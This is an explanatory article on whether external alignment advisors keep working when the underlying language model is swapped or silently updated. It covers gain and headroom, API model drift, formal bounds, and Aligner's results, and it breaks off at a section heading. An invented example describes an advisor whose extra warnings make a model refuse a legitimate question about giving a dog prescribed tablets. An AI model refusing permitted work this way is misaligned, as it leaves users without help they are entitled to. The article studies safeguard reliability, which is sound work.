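# Whether an external alignment advisor keeps working when the target model is swapped or updated

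## What an external advisor does and what transfer means

A large language model takes in text and produces text based on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay with the company. Among people who build on these models, alignment usually means getting a model to be helpful, truthful and unwilling to assist with harm, as its users and the public would want. Most alignment methods change the weights by further training. API customers can rarely do that, and their options are shrinking. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models on its own servers, but it will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

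An external advisor is a separate model, usually a small one, that steers a larger model, called the target model, only through the text that goes into or comes out of it. Because an advisor doesn't change the target's weights, its builders often call it "model-agnostic", meaning roughly that they can train it once and then attach it to any target.

The target model changes when a customer moves to a cheaper or stronger one, or when the provider retires the current one or alters it in place. People can measure whether the advisor still helps afterwards, but the answer depends a good deal on how they define "help" and "model-agnostic."

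### One request, three designs

In a hypothetical example, a user asks, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" Without an advisor, the target model names a sedative and guesses at a dose.

A corrector works after the target has answered the unchanged request. It reads both the request and the answer and writes a new answer, which is the only one the user sees. Here it might remove the suggestion to use a sedative, explain that drugging someone else's dog could kill it, and keep whatever the target had said about talking to the neighbour. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such a corrector on questions paired with original and improved answers.

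A prompt rewriter acts earlier. It reads only the request and writes a replacement, such as "Suggest safe and lawful ways to stop a neighbour's dog barking at night, and explain why medicating it would be dangerous." The target sees only this version, and its answer goes straight to the user. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewriter trained on about 14,000 pairs of original and improved prompts.

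An advice model leaves the request unchanged and writes advice that the target reads alongside it. For the dog it might write: "The user wants a quiet night. Do not name any drug. Say briefly why, then give two things to try this evening." *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this design. In one of its examples, a user called Matei preferred ten-word reviews, but the prompt did not mention this. When asked to advise on a review of *Frankenstein* for him, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 words before training and "about 8-10 words" after.

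Asawa and colleagues also built a three-step version in which the target makes a first attempt, the advice model comments on it, and the target revises. Like a corrector, this advice model reads the target's first attempt, but the target still writes the final text.

When the target changes, it matters whether the advisor or the target writes the final text. A corrector writes it, so its words reach the user regardless of how the target would have responded to them. A prompt rewriter or an advice model depends on how the target processes and acts on its text, which may differ between targets. Where a developer puts the advice can also matter. OpenAI documents a "developer" message that takes priority over the user's message, so the same sentence has more authority there than in a user message.

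### Three things "model-agnostic" can mean

Ji and colleagues describe their corrector as a "model-agnostic, plug-and-play module", and Cheng and colleagues write that their rewriter, "once learned, is model-agnostic". "Model-agnostic" can refer to at least three claims, which need very different evidence.

In the weakest sense, transfer means that the advisor doesn't need access to any target model's weights. A reader can check this from how the method works, and one successful run against a commercial API is enough to confirm it. All three designs meet this condition because they handle only text. This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the advisor helps.

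A stronger claim, which could be called universality, is that the advisor improves every model it is attached to. Supporting it requires measurements on many targets not used in training, including weak and strong models, cautious and compliant ones, and ideally some released after the advisor was finished. Testing a finite list of targets can't prove the claim, but one target that reliably gets worse is enough to refute it. The main results table in *Aligner* has more than two hundred entries, of which a handful are below zero, some of them small enough to be noise. Cheng and colleagues base their case partly on the training data, which included answers from several language models so that the rewriter would learn a general mapping. That is a reason to expect broad gains, but the gains still have to be measured.

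Parity is the claim that an old advisor does as well on a new target as an advisor trained for that target would. Testing it requires training a second advisor with the new target, on the same data and with the same budget, and running both. This is expensive, and avoiding that expense is much of the reason for wanting transfer. Asawa and colleagues estimated that a modest training run takes 32,000 calls to the target (200 examples, 20 passes through them, 8 attempts each), which would cost thousands of dollars on a frontier model. They trained with cheaper models instead, and they do not claim parity. They expect that training directly with a frontier model would work better.

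A paper can use the same adjective for access, which it establishes beyond doubt, for gains, which it supports with decent evidence on a dozen models, and for parity, which it doesn't address.

### Gain, headroom and a worked example

The basic quantity is the gain, the target's score with the advisor minus its score without it:

gain(advisor, target) = score(target with advisor) − score(target alone)

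A training target is a model whose behaviour shaped the advisor during training. An advisor may have several; Ji and colleagues collected answers from a range of open models. The native gain is the gain on a training target, and a transferred gain is the gain on any model the advisor did not train with.

Headroom is the room a target has left to improve:

headroom(target) = best attainable score − score(target alone)

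The best attainable score is sometimes obvious, such as 100% on a set of tax calculations, but sometimes it has to be estimated. On a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, Asawa and colleagues used a human expert's score of 51.6 as the reference point. GPT-4o mini scored 33.1 alone and GPT-5 scored 46.2, so their headroom was 18.5 and 5.4 points. Adding 10 points to GPT-5's score would put it above the expert's.

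An advisor may add less to a new model because that model has less room to improve, so a small transferred gain doesn't necessarily mean the advisor has become less effective. Even a large gain doesn't prove that it works as well as an advisor trained for the new model. The tax advisor in *How to Train Your Advisor* added 12 points to its training target and 18.4 to a stronger model it had never trained with, but an advisor trained for the stronger model might have added more.

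In this invented example, a team trains an advisor with target A and tests it on 100 requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. An answer earns a point if it is both safe and useful. The team then attaches the unchanged advisor to targets B and C.

| Target | Score alone | Score with advisor | Gain | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training target) | 60 | 80 | +20 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 80 | +10 | 30 |
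| C | 90 | 84 | −6 | 10 |

The advisor raises B's score by 10 points, half of its 20-point gain on A. Part of the shortfall is because B has less room to improve. On A, the advisor closed half of the gap to a perfect score, and closing half of B's gap would add 15 points. The other 5 missing points must have another cause, such as B following the advice less well.

The advisor makes C worse. Its net effect is the number of answers it repairs minus the number it spoils, and C had few to repair. For example, if the advisor repairs 4 of C's 10 bad answers but spoils 10 of its 90 good ones, C ends up with 16 bad answers instead of 10. An answer can be spoiled when the advisor adds a warning that C didn't need. C already refused to help sedate a neighbour's dog, but with the extra warning in its input, it also refuses to explain how to give a dog the tablets its vet prescribed.

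Access holds for all three targets, but universality fails on C. The average gain is +8, so reporting only the average would make the transfer look successful. To check parity, suppose the team trains a fresh advisor with B and B's score rises to 88. The old advisor was helping B, but by 8 points less than the fresh one.

This kind of harm also occurs in real experiments. When Asawa and colleagues attached an untrained advisor to GPT-4.1 mini, the model's accuracy on the tax problems fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. This shows that a capable model can give worse answers by following a bad advisor's text, though it doesn't test a good advisor paired with the wrong target.

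Published gains also come in different units, so figures from these papers are not directly comparable. The 27.4% improvement in the abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor* is the 18.4-point gain divided by the starting score of 67.2. Cheng and colleagues report how much more often judges preferred the answer to the rewritten prompt than the answer to the original, and Ji and colleagues report percentage increases in helpfulness and harmlessness.

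### What an API customer can see

In the cases so far, somebody chose to change the target model. If the model runs behind an API, the provider can also change it, and the customer can see little of that change.

The customer receives the model's text and some metadata. OpenAI's *API Overview* lists the common response headers, which give the customer's organisation, the processing time, the API version, a request identifier and the rate-limit status. None of these describes the model's weights or the system that runs them. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token it produced. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), these can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Not every provider offers them, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not return them.

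The customer does control the model name in the request. A snapshot is a name meant to stay fixed to one version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider may point at newer versions. For example, OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` four times between June and November 2026. Customers can't always tell from the name which kind it is. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `claude-sonnet-4-6` have the same format, but the first is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version and the second is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the confusion "a common misconception".

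Anyone who runs an advisor on a model alias agrees in advance to let the provider change the target model on its own schedule. OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one model family can respond differently to the same prompt, and recommends that production applications name a specific snapshot and keep a suite of tests. The warning also applies to an advisor's rewritten prompts and advice, because the target model receives them as prompts.

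Naming a snapshot postpones the problem, because providers retire snapshots, normally with notice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o mini snapshot on January 14, 2027, and recommended `gpt-6-luna` as the replacement. GPT-4o mini was the training target for several of the advisors that Asawa and colleagues built, so anyone using one of those advisors with it through the standard API has three months to find out how the advisor works with another model. With an announced replacement like this, the customer knows the date and can run both targets side by side before switching.

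A silent change gives no such chance, because the provider alters how a served model behaves without telling users beforehand, and the name in the request stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost and infrastructure among the reasons for modifying a model. For example, a provider can cut costs by serving a quantized copy, with the weights stored at lower precision. Behaviour can also change even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic says that it keeps the weights fixed for each model name, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from the substitution of one model for another. With drift, the provider considers itself to be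 serving the same model throughout, and tests designed to tell two different models apart will often miss the difference.

Documenting a model update after the fact helps somewhat, because customers who read the changelog know what to retest. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images without changing either model's name. Its changelog recommended that customers with image inputs rerun their evaluations.

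### Failure without an error message

Ordinary software tends to break visibly when it loses a component. For example, an API returns an error code when it is overloaded or receives requests too fast. An advisor that has stopped helping triggers no error, because it still writes fluent advice, the target still writes a fluent answer, and the request counts as a success. The only thing lost is the gain, which is the difference between the target's scores with and without advice, and the customer normally never collects the score without advice.

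A team that monitors only the quality of the final answers can miss this. Suppose an update to the invented target A, which scored 60 alone and 80 with the advisor, raises its unadvised score to 85 while its advised score stays at 80. The advisor now lowers the score by 5 points, but a dashboard that tracks only advised answers shows no change. To detect the problem, the team would have to run the same requests with the advisor switched off.

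It is harder to notice that an advisor has stopped working when its purpose is safety. Wrong figures from an advisor meant to improve tax returns will probably bring complaints. But requests for dangerous help may be rare, and people who get the dangerous answers they asked for have little reason to report them. A company could keep relying on the advisor as a safeguard for months because of tests it ran on an earlier version of the target.

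*You've Changed* (2025) argues that knowing about a "silent update" to a served model lets developers start debugging in the right place, though its method cannot establish why an application's behaviour changed. Detecting an update also does not show whether the advisor still works, because its benefit can survive a large change in the target but be lost after a small change in how the target handles advice. To find out, the team still has to run its test requests both with and without the advisor.

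## What theory predicts when the target model changes

Theory can identify what has to stay the same for an advisor to keep working, though it can't replace those test runs. The target has to respond to the advisor's text in the same way if the advisor is an advice model or a prompt rewriter, and it has to write the same kind of answer on its own if the advisor is a corrector.

### Executability

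Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *EXECTUNE*, give a formal account of advice models. They call the advice model a guide and the target a core. Faced with a situation s, such as a coding problem, the guide writes a piece of advice z with probability π_g(z | s). The core reads both and produces an output a with probability π_c(a | s, z). Summing over all the advice the guide might write gives the behaviour of the pair:

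π_gc(a | s) = Σ_z π_g(z | s) · π_c(a | s, z)

Only the first factor belongs to the advisor. A new target changes the second factor, and with it potentially the whole sum.

A target may be unable to parse a piece of advice, or may parse it and fail to carry it out. Lingam and colleagues therefore define executability, q(s, z), as the probability that the core's execution is "good" given the situation and the advice. What counts as good depends on the application. For code it might mean that the program passes its tests. Averaging q over the advice that the guide tends to write gives

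α(s) = Σ_z π_g(z | s) · q(s, z)

They then compare the pair with a teacher, a stronger and more expensive model working alone. The value of each is the total reward it can expect over a task of H steps, with at most Rmax per step. Their theorem states that

value(teacher) − value(guide and core) ≤ 2 · H · Rmax · E[1 − α(s)]

where E averages over the situations the teacher meets. On a single-step task worth one point, an α of 0.95 limits the gap to 0.10.

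The theorem assumes that whenever execution is good, the core behaves exactly as the teacher would, whatever the advice was. The pair then acts like the teacher with probability α and in some unknown way the rest of the time, so the gap can't be large if α is close to 1. Lingam and colleagues present this assumption as a modelling abstraction, and it rarely holds exactly. If "good" means passing the tests, good executions always pass, so they can't match the teacher's behaviour on any problem where the teacher sometimes fails. The theorem also leaves out the core's score without advice, so a high α doesn't show that the advice helps. A core that succeeds 95% of the time alone does worse with advice that it executes well 90% of the time.

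The factor 2H is also too small for long tasks. Suppose the core misreads the advice only at the first step, with probability ε, and a misreading forfeits all the reward. The expected loss is ε · H · Rmax. But the first step accounts for only 1/H of the situations in the average, so the stated bound is 2 · ε · Rmax, which is less than the loss once H exceeds 2. Replacing 2H with H² makes the bound hold. The experiments in *EXECTUNE* used one piece of advice and one answer per task, where the original bound holds. In a task with dozens of steps, a new target that misreads the opening advice could lose far more reward than the theorem's bound.

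None of these problems affects the definition of q, which already shows why transfer can fail. Executability belongs to a particular target. If the target changes and the advisor stays the same, α changes by

α_new(s) − α_old(s) = Σ_z π_g(z | s) · [q_new(s, z) − q_old(s, z)]

The weights in this sum are how often the advisor gives each piece of advice. So α depends mostly on how well the new target follows the advisor's most frequent advice, and it is unaffected by how badly the target follows advice the advisor never gives. Training selects the frequent advice to suit the old target. In one stage of ExecTune's training, a strong model proposes strategies, the intended target tries each one, and the guide learns only from those that succeed often enough. Lingam and colleagues prove that the surviving strategies have a high expected q, but only for the target that ran the trials.

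### An advisor with the wrong habits

In this invented example, an advisor can give advice as a checklist of steps or as a general principle. The table shows how often each kind leads to a successful answer.

| Advice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Principle | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both models succeed on 70% of requests without advice. A team trains the advisor with model 1, and it learns to write a checklist 90% of the time. Its scores are

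model 1: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87

model 2: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

The advisor raises model 1's score by 17 points but lowers model 2's by 17. Model 2 can still use advice, and it does better with principles than model 1 did. If the team retrains the advisor and it learns to state a principle 90% of the time, model 2 scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, a gain of 7 points.

Training the advisor further with model 1 makes it worse for model 2. An advisor that writes checklists with probability p scores 0.6 + 0.3p on model 1 and 0.8 − 0.3p on model 2, so raising p lowers the second score by as much as it raises the first. Once p passes one third, model 2 does worse with the advisor than without it.

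Reversals like this happen with real models. In *RCCM*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave several small models the same 120 mathematics questions, first with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning and then with a request for terse draft notes. On Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, the terse request raised the number of correct answers from 83 to 98, fixing 20 wrong answers and spoiling 5 right ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the number from 88 to 56, fixing 5 and spoiling 37. The two models ran with different length limits, so the difference may not be due to the models alone. The request was also a fixed prompt, not the output of a trained advisor.

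In another test, Zhang and Zhang asked for at most three short lines of reasoning. Qwen typically wrote four or five tokens, while Phi wrote more than 900. With a 2,048-token limit, Phi still matched the reference answer on 45 of 60 questions, up from 37 with the longer prompt. A review of its final answers found a smaller gain that could be due to chance. Whether a model follows advice doesn't always show whether the advice helps it, so a team that estimates q from compliance alone could misjudge transfer.

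*RCCM* also includes a bound on how much a gain can shift between targets. It sorts the outcomes into categories k, such as whether an answer finished normally or ran into the length limit. Let w(k) be how often a category occurs and μ(k) the average gain within it. Then

|gain_new − gain_old| ≤ 2 · TV(w_old, w_new) + Σ_k min[w_old(k), w_new(k)] · |μ_new(k) − μ_old(k)|

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The first term on the right covers a target that ends up in different categories, for example by running out of space more often. The second covers a target that finishes just as often but benefits less from the advice when it does. Evaluating either term requires data from both targets, and Zhang and Zhang offer the bound to account for a measured difference,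 not to predict one.

### The best rewriter depends on the target

There is a formal result for prompt rewriters too. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, considered a rewriter ρ that turns a request x into a new prompt x′ for a frozen target. They write R(x, x′) for the average reward of the target's answers to x′, judged against the original request. Training maximises this reward minus a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rewriter and its starting version ρ₀. KL divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the penalty keeps training from moving the rewriter too far. The optimal rewriter is

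ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp(R(x, x′) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The target enters this formula only through R, so the optimal rewriter changes only when the new target changes the differences in R between rewrites. If a new target earns 10 points more than the old one on every rewrite, Z(x) absorbs the increase and the old rewriter is still optimal, even though the new target is stronger.

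Substituting the formula back into the objective shows that, on the new target, the old optimal rewriter falls short of the new optimum by exactly λ · KL(ρ_old ‖ ρ_new), averaged over requests. In the example of checklists and principles above, suppose the advisor starts out choosing between them evenly and λ is about 0.137. Under the formula, the optimal advisor then uses checklists 90% of the time for model 1 and principles 90% of the time for model 2. The shortfall is 0.24, the difference between the retrained advisor's 0.77 and the old advisor's 0.53.

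Trivedi and colleagues also bound how much worse the best rewriter can perform than full fine-tuning of the target. The bound grows with the distance between the frozen target and its fine-tuned version, and with how much the target's answers vary across the starting rewriter's prompts. It shrinks as training moves the rewriter away from its starting point. But the bound applies to the rewriter that is optimal for a given target, so it offers no guarantee for one trained with an earlier target. They warn that a slight change in a prompt can profoundly change the answer. Under the theory, a new target could be sensitive to different changes than the old one.

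### What drops out of a corrector's objective

A corrector looks safer in theory because its training formula doesn't contain the target model. In Ji and colleagues' derivation of that formula, each training example has a request x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. The corrector, with adjustable parameters φ, gives y_c a probability μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x), and the target π gives y_o a probability π(y_o | x).

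The pair could arrive at y_c by way of many different first answers. The total probability of reaching it is at least the probability of the single route through the recorded y_o. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log π′(y_c | x) ≤ −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) − log π(y_o | x)

where π′ describes the target and corrector together. The aim is to make the left side small, so that good corrections become likely, and training does this by pushing down the right side. Adjusting φ affects only the first term on the right. Ji and colleagues drop the second and train the corrector to minimise the average of −log μ_φ(y_c | y_o, x) over the data.

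The second term measures how unlikely the target is to write the recorded answer. It is constant during training but varies between targets. If a new target is a thousand times less likely than the old one to write that answer, the right side rises by log 1000, or about 6.9, and training on the remaining term can't undo that increase. The corrector might still work well, but the inequality gives less information about whether it will.

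A corrector also depends on particular models through its training data. For their 50,000-example training set, Ji and colleagues collected answers from eight open models in the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised them. The set contains the kinds of mistakes those eight models make, but a later target may make mistakes that are rare in it, such as a long and confident answer with one unsafe step in the middle. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that the target's answers, as well as users' requests, can differ from the data a corrector was trained on.

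Changing the target model is a standard case of distribution shift, where a model meets different data in use from the data it learned on. The corrector's error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of requests and answers. For example, if a corrector mishandles 5% of answers from its training mix, and a new target's answers to the same requests are at a distance of 0.1 from that mix, it will mishandle at most 15% of the new answers.

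### How far corrected answers can differ

A similar argument compares two targets directly. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities with which they write each answer y to the same request, and let the same corrector μ handle both. The corrected outputs c then differ by

TV(corrected) = ½ Σ_c | Σ_y μ(c | y, x) · [π₁(y | x) − π₂(y | x)] |

≤ ½ Σ_y |π₁(y | x) − π₂(y | x)| · Σ_c μ(c | y, x)

= TV(original)

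The last step works because the corrector's probabilities add up to 1 for each answer, so the corrected outputs of two targets are never further apart than the original outputs. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) states for any random process that turns inputs into outputs.

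If a provider's update leaves a target's answers almost unchanged, the corrected answers and the corrector's gain will be almost unchanged too. For a swap between companies, though, the bound rules out almost nothing, because the two models' outputs can differ too much. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which of two models had written a text. For pairs of leading chat models of the time, the classifiers were right between 97.2% and 99.9% of the time. When half the texts come from each model, no classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the models' outputs. These accuracies therefore imply distances of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

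Models in the same family are harder to tell apart. Classification accuracy for pairs of Qwen 2.5 sizes ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%, which implies distances of at least 0.26 to 0.71. The true distances could be larger, because a better classifier might detect differences this one missed. But further training of a single model can change its outputs a lot. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time.

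A corrector may still work despite these distances, because total variation counts every difference, including harmless ones. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy. Much of what separates the models is therefore vocabulary, and a corrector may treat "Certainly!" and "Sure!" the same way.

Even a small distance doesn't guarantee a gain, because the inequality limits how much outputs differ and doesn't measure how good they are. Suppose that out of every 100 answers from the old target, the corrector repairs 30 bad ones and spoils 10 good ones, raising the score from 60 to 80. The new target differs only on the 30 answers that the corrector used to repair, which are now good but written in an unfamiliar style. The corrector spoils all 30, along with the same 10 as before, so the new target scores 90 alone and 50 with the corrector. The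 inequality holds with a distance of 0.3, but the corrector now lowers the score by 40 points instead of raising it by 20.

A corrector can also make all targets look alike by replacing every answer with the same refusal, but it would then be useless. The Dobrushin coefficient is the greatest distance between a process's outputs for any two inputs. *On the Contractivity of Privacy Mechanisms* (2018) notes that a coefficient close to zero means the process gives essentially the same output for every input, which severely reduces its usefulness. A corrector that copies every answer unchanged has a coefficient of 1 and preserves all the differences between targets. Ji and colleagues trained their corrector first to copy answers and then to correct them, so it probably preserves many of those differences.

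Advice models and prompt rewriters lack even this limited protection. Two targets could write identical answers to every ordinary request and still react in opposite ways to a checklist, so comparing their unadvised answers would not reveal the difference.

### Plain language and learned quirks

Asawa and colleagues reason that an advisor can still advise models other than the one it trained with, because it learns to write natural language. Chat models all learn to follow written instructions, so a clear sentence should have a fairly high q on any competent target. Some of what the paper's advisors learned also looks useful in general. One advisor for a coding agent learned to recommend searching files with the command `grep` instead of listing them with `ls`, a tip that a programmer could follow as easily as a model.

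Advice can also give the target knowledge it lacks. No model can work out from the prompt that Matei likes ten-word reviews, so advice that says so should help a new target about as much, provided the target can keep to the word limit. Advice that supplies public knowledge may help a stronger target less, because the target may already have that knowledge. Asawa and colleagues think that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge their Kalamang advisor could supply.

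The argument against transfer is that training can fit an advisor to the peculiarities of one target. The advisor gives advice, the target answers, and training adjusts the advisor according to the reward for that answer. The reward is the same whether the advice worked because it was true and clear or because of some peculiarity of that target. If one model happens to obey instructions in capital letters, the advisor will learn to use them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from prompts optimised for single models, which adapt to one model's failures and don't generally fix another's.

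When two agents train together on a cooperative game, they often settle on what *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) calls arbitrary conventions, which work only among agents that trained together. For example, two players might come to treat a hint about colour as an instruction to play the oldest card, which other players would not understand. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tests for this with cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs and comparing their scores with those of the original partners. Attaching an advisor to a target it has never been paired with is much the same test.

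The comparison probably overstates the danger. In those games both partners learn, so they can invent a code. A target behind an API stays fixed while the advisor trains, so the advisor has to find habits that the target already has. Many of those habits come from training on human text, and other models will share some of them. If so, an advisor should lose less effectiveness when the new target is closely related to the old one than when the new target comes from a different company.

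## Experiments with correctors placed after the target model

If a corrector works best on models like those in its training data, its gains should be smaller on models that contributed nothing to that data. The results in *Aligner* allow a rough check, because Ji and colleagues attached the same correctors to six target models that had supplied training answers and five that had not.

### The Aligner experiment

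Ji and colleagues collected answers from open models to 27,000 questions from public sources, and kept 57,000 question-and-answer pairs after filtering. For the 50,000 examples in the final training set, GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The remaining 23% may be answers that already met the project's principles, which Ji and colleagues left unchanged. They told the two AI editors to change as little as possible, and to change nothing if an answer was already harmless.

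The copying stage at the start of training is called an identity warm-up. Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that warming up improved the finished corrector, though they couldn't determine the best amount. They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters (2B, 7B and 13B).

Three of the targets were the commercial models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The other eight were open models: Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B, and three sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. Beaver and the Llama 2 Chat models had already been through safety training.

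The tests used five datasets. In Empathetic Dialogues, people describe emotional situations, and DialogSum tests how well models summarize conversations. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, with 700 prompts each, test how models handle harmful requests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Ji and colleagues list 4,300 training prompts drawn from Empathetic Dialogues, so the empathy results probably don't show how well a corrector handles an unfamiliar kind of request.

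For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 compared each original answer with its corrected version, and human annotators checked its verdicts. The score is a net win rate:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + draws + losses)

A score of 20% could mean that the corrected answer won 60 comparisons out of 100 and lost 40, or that it won 20 and drew 80. The score does not give the share of answers that were safe before or after correction. GPT-4 judged helpfulness and harmlessness with separate prompts. The helpfulness prompt told it to ignore safety, and both prompts discouraged it from declaring a tie.

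The results for the 7B corrector on four of the targets were:

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Alpaca-7B | Llama2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +27.7% | +90.4% | +99.4% | +95.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | +6.2% | +10.4% | +78.7% | +70.1% |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | +18.6% | +58.4% | +34.9% | +5.2% |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | +25.8% | +30.3% | +47.0% | +2.4% |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | +16.3% | +69.4% | +38.2% | −6.6% |
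| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | +28.0% | +42.1% | +70.7% | +4.1% |
| TruthfulQA | −1.2% | +2.0% | +11.8% | +9.1% |

The paper gives two averages for this corrector's effect on helpfulness. The abstract reports 68.9%, which matches the mean of the empathy and dialogue-summary columns across all eleven targets (82.5% and 55.2%). The body reports 21.9%, which matches the mean of the helpfulness columns for BeaverTails and HarmfulQA (27.6% and 16.1%). The lower figure is the better guide for anyone who wants a corrector as a safeguard, because it comes from the kind of request a safeguard has to handle. The average for harmlessness is 23.8% in both places.

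### What the gains consist of

Some corrections clearly make unsafe answers safer. When a user asked how to traumatise someone physically without being arrested, Alpaca-7B listed slapping, biting and kicking. The corrector replaced the list with a statement that causing trauma is harmful and a suggestion to talk to the person.

The gains on GPT-4 are harder to interpret. In one example, a user asked for brothels in Tokyo that admit foreigners, and GPT-4 declined in a single sentence. The 13B corrector expanded this into a paragraph that also declined, added remarks about minors and consent, and suggested joining a community group. A judge may prefer the longer refusal, but neither answer gives the user the list. Ji and colleagues attribute part of the gains to cases like this, where the corrector adds information to a bare refusal.

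The corrector also made the targets' answers more alike in length. The range of average lengths across the eleven targets fell from about 259 units on the paper's measure to 144. GPT-4's average rose from 80 to 128 and Claude 2's from 26 to 90, while Llama2-70B-Chat's fell from 286 to 210. On both safety datasets, helpfulness gains were largest for Claude 2, which had the shortest answers before correction, and smallest for Llama2-70B-Chat, which had the longest.

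The judges' preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain all of the measured improvement. In a double-blind check on four targets with the 2B corrector, human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness came within 4 points of GPT-4's. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that adjusts for length, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%.

### How much the negative results mean

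The main table has 231 results across the three corrector sizes, and six are negative. Three of these are for the 7B corrector on helpfulness in HarmfulQA: −6.6% with Llama2-70B-Chat, −5.7% with Llama2-7B-Chat and −1.0% with Vicuna-33B. The other three are for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, at −0.5%, −1.2% and −0.2% for the three corrector sizes.

These losses are weak evidence against universality. With 700 prompts and no ties, chance could move a net win rate by about 7 points in either direction, and ties would narrow that range. The two larger losses fall just inside the 7-point range. The 2B and 13B correctors also improved the same two models' helpfulness on HarmfulQA, by 6% to 21%, so if the losses are real, they are specific to one corrector and not to the method.

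The same margin applies to small gains. All four of the 7B corrector's results for Llama2-70B-Chat on the safety datasets fall inside it. Correctors of every size made this model's answers more harmless, with gains between 1.9% and 7.6%, so they probably helped a little. Ji and colleagues note that the model's original answers already had a higher average safety score than the corrections in the training data. A corrector trained on those corrections can't be expected to make the model's answers much safer.

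### Targets that supplied no training answers

Alpaca-7B, the three Vicuna models and the two smaller Llama 2 Chat models supplied original answers for training. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat did not. Averaging the published results for the 7B corrector gives:

| Mean gain on the two safety datasets | Six models that supplied answers | Five that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 29.7% | 16.7% |
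| Helpfulness | 22.6% | 21.0% |

The harmlessness gain is a little over half as large on the models that supplied no answers, as expected if correctors work best on familiar kinds of mistakes. But the comparison is badly confounded by how safe the models were to begin with. Alpaca-7B, which supplied answers, had no safety training and gained 58.9% on average. Without it, the mean gain for the models that supplied answers falls to 23.9%. Of the five models that supplied no answers, three were commercial products and two had safety training, so most of them probably had fewer dangerous answers to correct. The paper doesn't report the models' scores before correction in a form that would show whether the smaller gain came from this or from a failure to transfer.

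Two of the five target models, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, together wrote half of the corrections used to train the corrector, so it learned partly from their style. GPT-4 was also the judge. Without these two, the mean harmlessness gain across GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B is 17.8%, close to the figure for all five.

The similar helpfulness averages depend heavily on Claude 2, which gained 63.9%, while the other four models gained 10.3% on average. With so few target models, one with unusually short answers can determine whether helpfulness appears to transfer.

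These results show that a corrector can improve models whose answers it never trained on. Claude 2 improved on every test with every size of corrector. But Ji and colleagues didn't train a second corrector on Claude 2's own answers, so the results don't show whether the original corrector works as well as one trained for Claude 2.

An alternative to the 7B corrector is self-correction, in which the target criticises and revises its own answer, so no transfer is involved. With GPT-4 as the target, self-correction raised helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, while the corrector raised them by 17.5% and 26.9%. A team with a strong new target would therefore want to know whether an old corrector beats self-correction, as well as whether it improves on the target's uncorrected answers.

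Outside safety, the gains were mostly in weaker models. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the 7B corrector improved the eight open models by 2.4% to 12.8%, but it improved none of the three commercial models by more than 0.4%.

### Separating headroom from transfer

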